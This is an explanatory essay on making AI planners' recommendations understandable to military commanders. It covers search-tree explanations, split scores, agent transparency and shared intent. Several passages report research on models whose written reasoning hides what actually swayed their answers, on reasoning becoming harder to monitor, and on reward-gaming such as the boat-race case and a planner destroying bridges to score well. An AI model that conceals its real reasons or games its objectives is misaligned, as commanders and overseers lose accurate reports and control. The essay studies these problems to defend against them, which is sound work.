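The totals alone, 50 for plan A and 40 for plan B, suggest that plan A is somewhat better. The rows show that it gets five more units across but loses four more. They also show that the ranking is fragile, since plan B would win if each lost unit subtracted more than 12.5 points instead of ten. With the rows, a commander can decide whether five more crossings are worth four more lost units, a tradeoff the totals don't show.

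To produce such a table, the designer has to define the score as a sum of weighted goals. The simulator then records each goal separately in every run, the planner averages each one, and the display subtracts one plan's figures from the other's. This takes little extra work if the software already adds up its score from parts. For example, the bus-dispatch planner in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that combines the share of trip requests served, the timing of pick-ups and the timing of drop-offs, each with its own weight. If a neural network gives each position a single number, engineers would have to retrain it with a separate output for each goal.

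The table does not explain why plan A loses eight units, and it covers only the goals included in the score. If the planner gives no points for keeping a reserve, no row will show that a plan spends it. A commander can take in three goals at a glance, but with thirty, the table would have to show only a selection.

### Asking the search tree

A commander may want to check a single condition, such as whether the guns are always silent before the armour starts to cross. The search tree contains the planner's answer, spread over thousands of positions. An and colleagues wrote software that retrieves it with computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures. "A" means on all branches and "E" on at least one. "G" means at every point from now on and "F" at some point. The condition about the guns becomes:

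AG(armour on a bridge → guns destroyed)

Their software is for dispatchers who assign passengers to buses. The dispatcher fills in the blanks in a prepared question, such as why the passenger was not assigned a different vehicle. The software converts the question into one or more formulas, checks every position in the tree against them and records each violation. It then inserts the results into prepared sentences. In one example, the answer was that the passenger might arrive 19 to 27 minutes late, mainly because the vehicle would make about four other stops first.

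When a dispatcher asks about an alternative, the software first checks whether it would break any hard limits, such as the number of seats. It compares punctuality only if it finds no such violation. If the search has barely examined the alternative, the dispatcher can have the software resume searching that branch. This takes more computation than checking formulas against a stored tree.

The example also gave the share of times the vehicle would be late as about 10%. The software calculates such percentages from the positions in the search tree, and the search deliberately visits some branches more than others, so the figure could be far from the actual chance that the passenger arrives late. Likewise, "on all branches" covers only the branches the program stored, so a commander would be wrong to read "the guns are always silent" as a promise about the battle.

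Prepared questions also limit what people can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses a language model to interpret questions in everyday English. The model assigns each question about a decision to one of 26 types and writes the matching logical expression. Ordinary software then computes the evidence from the tree. Some questions need a figure from a single position, some need averages over many positions, and the hardest require comparing two branches. The language model then writes the answer from the results.

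The researchers tested the system on 620 questions with written reference answers. An automatic check found 72% of its answers factually consistent when it used GPT-4, compared with 42% for the related model GPT-4o without the logic. The open model Llama 3.1 reached 68% with the logic and 26% without it. The logic helped a great deal, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed the check. Some failures could be dangerous in a command post, because a model that misreads the question may return a correct answer to a different one. If the commander asks whether the guns are silent before the crossing and the software checks whether they are silent after it, the reply will look just as reassuring. Showing the commander how the software interpreted the question would catch some of these errors.

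### How to test an explanation

Researchers judge explanations by whether users like them, whether they help users predict the system, and whether they improve users' decisions. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. An and colleagues had 82 people rate their logic-based explanations of bus plans against a map and a drawing of the search tree. The explanations scored higher on understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in assessing the planner's reliability. Participants did not have to predict a bus assignment or decide whether to accept one, so the ratings mainly show which display they preferred.

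The US defence research agency DARPA pushed the field towards harder tests with its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme planned to measure users' satisfaction, task performance, mental models, trust and ability to correct the system. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict it. In 2021, David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*. Experiments by 11 teams supported the finding that users prefer a system that gives explanations to one that gives only decisions. Improving users' performance was harder, because the task had to be difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of reading explanations could make people do worse.

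An Oregon State University team in the programme tested split scores in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). Anderson and colleagues had 124 people watch a program play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the program expected from an action. A second saw a map of the parts of the screen that most affected the program's choice, a form of feature attribution. A third saw both, and a fourth got no explanation. Only the group that saw both had a significantly better mental model of the program than the group with no explanation.

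Later studies have shown more directly that the measures can disagree. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that users could act on with placebic ones, which sound like explanations but contain nothing useful, such as "The planner chose this road because it best meets the requirements." Only the useful explanations improved users' understanding and decisions, but users were about equally satisfied with the system in both cases. The test for equal satisfaction only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.048), so a small difference remains possible. Users who performed well also gave both kinds of explanation higher ratings. A commander's high rating after a successful exercise may therefore reflect the success rather than the quality of the explanations.

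People's preferences among plans are an equally poor guide. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people worked through mathematics and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models, and also chose which plan they preferred from pairs. Across 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan and 5,584 preferences, the plans people preferred were not reliably the ones that helped them reach the right answer. Quiz questions are very different from military operations, but officers who choose between two well-written courses of action have even less chance to find out that they chose badly.

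Testing decisions directly is slower. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people had 15 minutes to find the best plan they could, with a bonus of up to £5 depending on its quality. About half questioned the planner through fixed templates and the rest through a language model. The bonus gave participants a reason to use the explanations to find a better plan. However, the researchers excluded people who never used the explanations or never found a workable plan, and such users might be common in a busy command post.

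Correctly predicting the planner's recommendations does not guarantee good decisions either. Suppose the convoy's commander has learned that the planner keeps heavy trucks off any bridge with a posted limit below their weight, and can now predict every route it will choose. If the engineers reinforced the bridge last night and nobody updated the data, the commander will correctly predict that the planner will recommend the long road, and will approve a needless detour. Conversely, if the planner is nearly always right, an empty explanation that persuades everyone to accept its plans would raise the average quality of decisions even though nobody understood the plans.

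A headquarters that wants to test its own planner's explanations should therefore include recommendations that rest on wrong facts. In one exercise the bridge limit is correct, in another it is out of date, and in a third the trucks are lighter than the database shows. The staff can then count how often officers accept the sound plans and reject the others, with and without explanations. This is simple for the convoy because an engineer can determine how much weight a bridge will hold. For a plan against a thinking enemy, the people who run the exercise first have to agree on which recommendations were wrong, and they may have only a simulator to judge by.

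## Whether the explanation gives the real reason

An explanation can cite correct facts and still misreport why a system made its recommendation. Suppose the convoy planner recommends the 70 km road because somebody typed into its instructions that the commander prefers that road. Its explanation instead cites the 20-tonne limit on the short road's bridge. The limit exists and would be a good reason, but it played no part in the recommendation.

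A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the recommendation, while a plausible one convinces the reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), the language technology researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg warn against confusing the two, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They add in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right. Designing explanations to persuade may therefore make it harder for users to judge whether to believe them.

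Plausible explanations may still be more faithful on average. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on two sets of test questions, and larger models tended to write better explanations. The sample was small, and another language model judged the plausibility. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about whether a particular convincing explanation is true.

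A commander does not always need a faithful explanation. If the engineers confirm the weight limit, the long road is the right choice regardless of why the planner recommended it. Faithfulness matters more when nobody can confirm the reason, as with a forecast of the enemy's next move, and when the facts change. If the engineers later reinforce the bridge, the commander will expect the planner to switch to the short road, but a planner that was following the note about the commander's preference will keep recommending the long one.

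### A language model that reads the search tree

A search planner can store every position it visited, so its designers can check an explanation against the record. An and colleagues built software for bus dispatchers that computes its evidence with logical formulas, which experts have to revise when the planning problem changes. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) dropped the formulas and had a language model, Llama 3.3, work directly from the record of the search.

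1. The planner saves its search tree, with the visits and value estimate of each position.
2. The language model works out what kind of question the user is asking and which position, action or path it concerns.
3. A set of rules, with a person in the loop, determines whether the tree contains enough evidence for an answer.
4. If it does not, the planner runs more simulations from the position in question.
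5. The language model writes an answer from the question and the statistics.

Lu and colleagues tested the framework on FrozenLake, a standard puzzle in which a program must cross ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. The ice is slippery, so the program does not always move in the direction it chose. They wrote 21 questions by hand and paired each with a saved tree.

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
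| Identified the type of question | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Identified the position | 20 of 21 (95.2%) |
| Identified the action | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |
| Identified the path | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Judged correctly whether the tree could answer | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Answer mentioned the program's chosen action | 16 of 21 (76.2%) |
| Answer mentioned the risk | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Answer mentioned the action the user asked about | 19 of 19 (100%) |
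| Answer passed all three mention checks | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |

The paper's running text gives slightly different counts for the answers, such as 15 mentions of the chosen action instead of 16. The hand-written rules correctly judged whether the tree could answer every time, but with only 21 questions, their long-run success rate could be as low as 84%. The language model got the action wrong in six questions, so a user could receive an answer about a different move.

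The last four rows show only whether an answer mentioned the right items, not whether its statements about them were true. Lu and colleagues publish one sample answer, to the question of why the program moved left. The answer consists of prose followed by a list of data. According to the prose, left had the highest average value, and the program rejected down and right because of their high risk rates and lower values.

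| Move | Average value | Risk rate in the prose | Risk rate in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The risk of moving down is 34.1% in the prose and 78.4% a few lines below. If the lower figure is correct, down was the safest of the three moves and risk cannot be why the program rejected it. If the higher figure is correct, down was riskier than left, but the figure in the prose is wrong. A user would have to open the tree to find out which figure is correct. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for leaving out some available moves, but do not mention the conflicting figures. An answer like this can pass their checks because it names the moves and gives a risk for each rejected one.

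Risk may not have been the reason in either case. The planner counts visits and estimates values, and Lu and colleagues mention no step in which it compares risk rates. The lower average values of down and right are the more likely reason, since those averages already reflect the simulated falls. A program that copied each number from the tree into a fixed sentence would have prevented the misquotation, but it would still have cited the risk if its designer had written it that way.

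Lu and colleagues ran no user study and call their results preliminary. Nobody has measured whether a dispatcher or a staff officer would notice the two risk rates, or what they would do next.

### Language models that explain their own plans

When a language model drafts a plan, there is no search tree to compare with its explanation. Reasoning models, a newer kind of language model, write out working steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps in the same way as any other text, so they may not accurately record how it reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The steps may justify an answer the model had already reached, or they may look coherent without leading from the question to the answer.

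Researchers test whether a model's explanation gives the real reason for its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions its influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, against 7% for the ordinary model built on the same base. When the hint was a black square next to the suggested answer, R1's reasoning mentioned its influence 25% of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model gave that as the reason for changing its answer.

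Training may explain part of the gap. Developers of ordinary models often use a second model to score whole responses, including the reasoning, while R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the scoring model, and it preferred responses that hid the cue. A scoring model that has no information that the answer has switched may treat a remark about the professor as a mistake. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not have the developers' scoring models.

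Anthropic ran similar tests in April 2025 with several kinds of hint. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often made up arguments for those answers.

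Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and the number of active parameters explained little of the difference. R1 acknowledged it in 74.8% of cases, far above the 39% Anthropic reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient and that the model itself may have changed. His two methods of judging gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same responses, so comparisons within a study are more informative than any single rate.

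Models acknowledged a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. A planner's instructions are unlikely to include an answer key, but they may well include yesterday's plan or a remark about which bridge the general favours. If the model follows such a remark without mentioning it, the commander will mistake their own opinion for independent analysis.

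An officer who receives a finished plan with a paragraph of justification sees much less than one who can also read the model's reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short final answer also leaves less room to mention anything.

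Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a cause and still be accurate about the rest. A model performs many calculations in parallel, so any readable account has to omit most of them. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced the whole text with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, which shows that the text had mattered even though it omitted the hint. Another test makes a model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For one small model, some step mattered in at least half of the cases the test could assess.

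Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. With 16 attempts, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was a black square or a hidden label, so some influences seem to stay out of the text even over many attempts. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful. A commander also reads only one explanation, and an honest summary that happens to leave out the general's remark would mislead just as much as an invented one.

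Planted hints are artificial, and none of these experiments used military plans. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models without planted hints and found that they often seem to lean towards an answer because of the form of the question, then write reasoning that supports it. The researchers call their results preliminary because they did not trace the calculations inside the models.

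Developers became more cautious about written reasoning in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wants to preserve written reasoning as a safeguard but also calls for audit methods that do not depend on it. Exame reports that access to the reasoning helped AI checkers catch violations in some tests and made them miss more in others.

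In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave reasons to expect further decline. Better initial training and some design changes help a model solve problems without writing down the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. A headquarters that finds a planner's explanations reliable this year would therefore have to retest them after each change of model.

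### Models simple enough to read

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use only models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would amount to the model itself, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in one out of ten, users cannot tell which one, so they cannot rely on the other nine either.

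Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. She finds that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful variables. Her main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, an opaque commercial tool that some American courts use.

A planner with three readable rules could also choose the convoy's route. It would exclude closed roads, exclude roads with a weight or height limit that the trucks exceed, and take the shortest of the rest. These rules are the explanation, so the explanation is always faithful to how the planner chooses. An officer who reads them would notice that they ignore ambushes, an omission that is much harder to find in the weights of a neural network.

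The objection is that nobody may be able to write such a model for a whole campaign. The rules for the convoy work because a road is either passable or not, and no one is trying to stop the trucks. In TigerClaw, the best way to divide the force among the bridges depends on the enemy's guns, the order of the attacks and how each side reacts. Three rules would ignore most of this, and 10,000 rules would be no easier to understand than the search tree.

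Rudin's evidence also comes from predictions about single cases, where researchers can compare a simple model with a complicated one on thousands of known outcomes, and no such record exists for campaigns. The objection therefore does not prove that a good readable model is impossible, and a commander who accepts her argument could decide that an opaque planner should not be used for such serious decisions. The staff would then keep planning by hand, with far fewer options.

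A headquarters can also use readable models for part of the work. Explicit rules like those that can check an agent's fuel and timings could screen the manoeuvres that an opaque planner proposes. Young describes a related method by Lyu and colleagues for language models. The model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer, so the written steps are the ones that led to it. The translation can still be wrong, and the method does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can put into code, such as what the enemy will do after losing the bridge.

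### Changing the stated reason

Rerunning a planner with one assumption changed shows how robust its plan is. An operator can test the planner's explanation in the same way, by changing the reason it gave. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets out the underlying principle that a check is useful only if the explanation could fail it, and that a claim about a cause implies that changing the cause would have made a difference.

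Suppose a language model recommends the northern bridge and explains that the enemy guards it lightly. Its instructions also note that the commander favoured this bridge in an earlier exercise. The staff runs the model 20 times on each of three versions of the input. The figures are invented.

| Input | Northern bridge recommended |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 |
| Strong enemy force at the northern bridge | 17 of 20 |
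| Note about the commander's preference deleted | 5 of 20 |

The explanation does not give the real reason. A strong guard hardly affected the recommendation, while deleting a note that the explanation never mentioned reversed it. Testing only the stated reason would not have revealed the real cause, so the staff also has to vary anything else in the input that might sway the model, starting with opinions and earlier plans. The runs on unchanged input are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so one run of each version could have misled the staff.

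Changing a number slightly can show whether the planner uses a reason in the way its explanation describes. If the convoy planner compares weights, it should keep the 26-tonne trucks off the short road when the bridge's limit is 25 tonnes and send them that way when the limit is 27. A planner that still avoids the road at 27 tonnes may be avoiding every bridge with a posted limit. Its explanation would then be wrong, even though the limit did influence the result.

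A real reason can also fail the test. If a landslide has blocked the short road as well, raising the weight limit alone won't change the recommendation, so the staff has to remove both obstacles from the input. A change can also contradict other parts of the input. If the staff puts a strong force at the northern bridge but leaves in an intelligence summary that calls the bridge lightly guarded, the planner may follow the summary, and the result won't show whether the explanation gave the real reason.

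Engineers with access to a model's written reasoning can also test whether it gives the real reason for an answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the other eight probably came after the decision. Those eight may still describe the decision correctly, so the result is a warning and not proof that the explanation is false.

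In peacetime, officers could also show the system a plan it had rejected and ask why it recommended that plan. If it justifies the rejected plan as confidently as the plans it did recommend, its justifications are not evidence that a plan is good. Researchers test explanation methods in a similar way by scrambling a model's weights. If a method produces the same explanation afterwards, that explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned.

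How long the change-the-reason check takes depends on the planner. COA-GPT produced a plan within seconds, so a staff could make the 60 runs in the table while still reading the first draft. A search planner that needs a night of simulations would need another night for each new run. A staff using it might be able to test only one reason before the attack, and should choose one that the recommendation depends on and that no patrol or engineer can confirm.

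## Shared understanding between commander and machine

Changing an AI planner's stated reason can show whether that reason affected its plan, but not whether the planner was working towards what the commander wanted. Officers can also misunderstand orders, and armies design much of their training to prevent this.

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) makes shared understanding one of the seven principles of mission command, an approach in which commanders state the result they want and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Commanders, staffs and partners should share an understanding of the environment, the operation's purpose, the problems and how to solve them. Without it, according to the manual, subordinates cannot act effectively on their own. Australian doctrine makes the commander responsible for ensuring that everyone in the organisation understands the problem, according to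 *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

According to the American manual, each level of command sees the situation slightly differently, so shared understanding does not require identical views. Agreement on the outcome matters more than agreement on the method. People build shared understanding slowly, through common schooling, training and frank discussion, and they lose it if they stop communicating.

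One of the manual's examples is an exchange of letters in the American Civil War. In April 1864, Grant wrote to Sherman asking him to break up Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as possible into enemy country. He left the method to Sherman but asked for his plan of operations. Sherman replied six days later with his plan and restated the aim in his own words, which included keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against any other Union force. Grant could judge from the reply whether Sherman had understood him.

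### Situation awareness, mental models and common ground

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. Mica Endsley's theory, summarised in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An officer reaches all three levels by spotting three fuel trucks in a drone picture, recognising a refuelling point and expecting the enemy's tanks to move at dusk.

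A mental model lasts longer because it concerns how things generally work. Team members have a shared mental model to the extent that their individual models overlap. For example, a gun crew that has trained together can load and fire with little talking. Tong (2026), in the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, lists four subjects on which the models need to overlap: the task, the equipment, each member's skills, and who does what and when. Tong also reports that research on human teams has linked the quality of shared models to performance.

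Common ground is what the people in a conversation know that they all know. *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, describes how speakers build it. One person says something, the other signals that they understood, and they move on once both believe the meaning is clear enough for their purpose. If a commander mentions "the northern bridge", an officer asks whether that is the steel one, and the commander confirms it, they have added to their common ground.

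A headquarters that uses an AI planner can lack information, common ground or a mental model of the planner, and each gap has a different remedy. A commander who has not heard that a bridge is down needs the report. If the commander and the planner have both received the report, the commander may still be unable to tell from the plan whether the planner used it. Displaying the time of the latest bridge report would close this gap in common ground. A commander who does not know that the planner counts a lost unit as ten points lacks part of a mental model, which more reports will not supply.

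### What the operator and the planner each need

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a scheme by the psychologist Joseph Lyons for what operators and machines need to know about each other. The operator needs to know the machine's purpose, its current task, how it analyses information and what it can sense. Lyons gives the example of a robot that finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this will know to take over if somebody has tampered with the sensors. The machine needs information about the people, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the operator is overloaded.

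For a river crossing like TigerClaw, the two directions might look like this:

| Subject | What the operator needs to know about the planner | What the planner needs from the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | It adds points for units across the river and subtracts points for losses | Why the force is crossing and what happens afterwards |
| Equipment | Its simulated enemy holds fixed positions, and its map dates from 06:00 | Which units are short of fuel, crews or ammunition |
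| Skills | It has no information about enemy morale | Which staff officer can check which assumption |
| Roles | It does not replan when a new report arrives | Which changes the commander wants to approve |

The designers could put most of the middle column on a single page. The right-hand column is harder, because people in a headquarters rarely write such things down. The US Army even tells commanders to leave some of them out of orders, which should never repeat what is standard procedure or what the force commonly understands. A statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down have to remember it.

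Short orders work because their readers have had the same schooling as the writer, which an AI planner has not. A language model may have learned much published doctrine in training, but it cannot have learned what a particular commander's staff has come to take for granted this week.

### A plan that meets every objective and defeats the purpose

Suppose the commander in TigerClaw sets three objectives: destroy all seventeen enemy units, take Lion by 18:00 and lose no more than four of the sixteen friendly units. The attack is needed because a fresh brigade with 1,200 vehicles will cross after dark and has to reach the hills beyond Lion before enemy reserves arrive at dawn. The commander does not include keeping the bridges intact in the order, because every officer in the task force knows that the brigade needs them to cross.

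In the planner's simulations, the enemy sometimes counterattacks across the river, and guarding four bridges ties down units that could be fighting. The highest-scoring plan therefore sends the whole force over one bridge and has the aviation units destroy the other three. Each bridge carries 60 vehicles an hour. The figures are invented.

| Result | Three bridges destroyed | All four bridges kept |
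|---|---|---|
| Enemy units destroyed | 17 | 17 |
| Lion taken at | 15:00 | 17:00 |
| Friendly units lost | 2 | 4 |
| Time the brigade needs to cross | 20 hours | 5 hours |

The planner compares only the first three rows. Both plans meet every objective, and the one that destroys the bridges takes Lion earlier and with half the losses. If the brigade starts crossing at 20:00, it finishes at 01:00 with four bridges, but with only one it finishes at 16:00 the next day, long after the enemy's reserves have arrived.

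The planner could explain this recommendation faithfully, and even a breakdown of its score by goal would look sound, because the breakdown has no row for the brigade.

A commander who reads "destroy three bridges" would probably stop the plan at once. Other versions of the mistake are harder to see. A plan might use up the engineers or smoke ammunition the brigade was counting on, even though its orders look normal.

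*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a program trained on a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. No armed force seems to have published a comparable case from an operation.

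The staff could add a rule that the planner must leave at least three bridges standing. The next plan might comply but fight the main battle on the bridges' approach roads, filling them with wrecks. Each rule prevents only the problem it names, while stating the purpose as a result, such as "the brigade is across by 02:00", also covers damage that nobody thought to list. But the simulation then has to continue past the capture of Lion until the brigade has crossed, and a simulator built to end when the objective falls cannot score that result.

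Existing doctrine would also have helped. The US Army suggests that commanders describe the end state in terms of friendly forces, the enemy, terrain and civilians, and having to describe the terrain might have prompted somebody to mention the bridges. Each commander's intent also has to fit within the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. A staff could give the planner those two statements as well as its own commander's, and the division commander's statement would presumably mention the brigade.

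The planner could also do as Sherman did and, before it starts, list the purpose as it has recorded it, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and any assumptions the order doesn't state. The commander could correct such a list in a minute. With COA-GPT, by contrast, the operator's wish for control of the air reached the software only after the first draft.

A language model can write a convincing list and then plan without using it, just as it can give a reason that did not affect its choice. The staff can check this with two plans that differ only in how many bridges survive. If the planner still ranks the plan that destroys more bridges first after the staff has entered the brigade's crossing, the purpose has not affected its ranking. A search planner with a fixed score will fail this check whatever text the staff enters, until an engineer changes the score.

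### The agent transparency model

Much of the research on how operators come to understand machines follows a model of agent transparency that Chen and colleagues published for the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Agent transparency is the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand the intent, performance, plans and reasoning of an agent, which can be a robot or a program. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to information about the agent.

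- **Level 1, what the agent is doing.** The display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For TigerClaw, it might show the three objectives and a proposal to cross by two bridges at 04:00.
- **Level 2, why.** The display adds the reasoning and the constraints that the agent took into account. For TigerClaw, it might show why the agent rejected one bridge and four.
- **Level 3, what it expects.** The display adds predicted results, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty. The force should take Lion by 17:00 in about 52 of 100 attempts, and the state of the bridges is the main unknown.

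In Endsley's theory, a person needs the lower levels to reach the higher ones. Chen and colleagues do not require a display to show every level. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. This is risky if the outcome depends on an assumption shown only at Level 2, but the missing brigade would be easiest to notice at Level 1, where the display lists the goals.

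Chen and colleagues expected the extra information to add to the workload of the operator, who has to read it. They thought Level 3 would offset part of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do. They expected transparency to lower trust when it revealed that an agent was unreliable.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a main plan and a second choice, and every participant worked with three levels of transparency. Bhaskara reviewed this experiment and four others. Information about the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, with no apparent effect on response time or reported workload.

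More information did not always help. In one experiment in Bhaskara's review, Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. Participants did better when they could see the agent's reasoning, but worse again when the display added more detail. In another experiment, showing predicted outcomes and reasoning improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. This is a problem for a planner, because a commander needs to know how uncertain a forecast is.

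van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) took a wider view in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found 17 experiments published up to January 2021, nine of them military and eight based on the model by Chen and colleagues. In the experiments closest to a commander's task, the agent proposed a plan and the participant had to accept or reject it, for example to defend a base with unmanned vehicles. One of these found that people accepted correct proposals and rejected incorrect ones more often as transparency increased, and a similar study replicated the result.

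Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, with mixed results. One used both factual questions and self-ratings. When the display was more transparent, participants answered the questions better but did not rate their own awareness any higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may measure confidence more than awareness. A headquarters that asked its officers only whether they felt better informed could therefore miss an improvement, or perhaps report one that had not happened.

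Only two experiments in the review found that transparency increased workload, while several found a decrease. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes an older target-classification experiment in which Helldin and colleagues compared operators who had no support, a proposed classification, or a proposed classification with its reasoning. Transparency improved performance but also increased workload and decision time. The condition with reasoning put far more information on the screen than the others, so the quantity of information may have mattered as much as its content.

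Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators. When displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, operators reported a lower workload and noticed more faults. In the third experiment, an agent ran the cold start of a whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. With these displays, operators handled disturbances no better, noticed fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information. Watching the agent's displays may have left them less attention for the plant. A planner that coordinates a whole operation resembles the third experiment more than the others, so that result should worry a headquarters most.

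Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants. All 17 predate planners built on today's language models. They are good evidence that showing an agent's reasoning usually helps people judge a small, well-defined proposal, but much weaker evidence that it helps a staff judge a forty-order plan.

### When an update moves the errors

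Operators also learn about a planner from experience, including where it tends to go wrong. This part of their mental model tells them when to check the planner, but it is hard to measure. In a workshop proposal titled *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) note that researchers have used interviews, drawings, comprehension scales and prediction tests, which rest on different assumptions and are hard to compare. They expect AI agents to make the problem worse because agents adapt and act across a user's files and applications. In one of their examples, a programmer wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read certain files and so sends sensitive data to an outside company.

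A user's correct mental model of a program can become wrong when the program changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants judged whether simulated products were defective, with advice from a program, and learned from feedback when the advice was wrong. Some then received an update that made the program more accurate by itself but moved its errors to different cases, and the person and program together did worse.

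Suppose, for example, that 75 of 100 convoy routes run through valleys and 25 through mountains. The old planner chooses the right road for all 75 valley routes but only 5 of the mountain ones, so it is right 80 times. The staff has learned to accept its valley routes and plan the mountain ones by hand, and gets 20 of those 25 right. Together they are right 95 times.

The new version of the planner gets all 25 mountain routes right but only 65 of the 75 valley routes, for a total of 90. The staff has no reason to change its habits, so it still accepts all the valley routes and plans the mountain routes by hand, getting 20 of those right. The planner has improved from 80 correct routes to 90, but the headquarters has fallen from 95 to 85 and would now do better to accept every recommendation.

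Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

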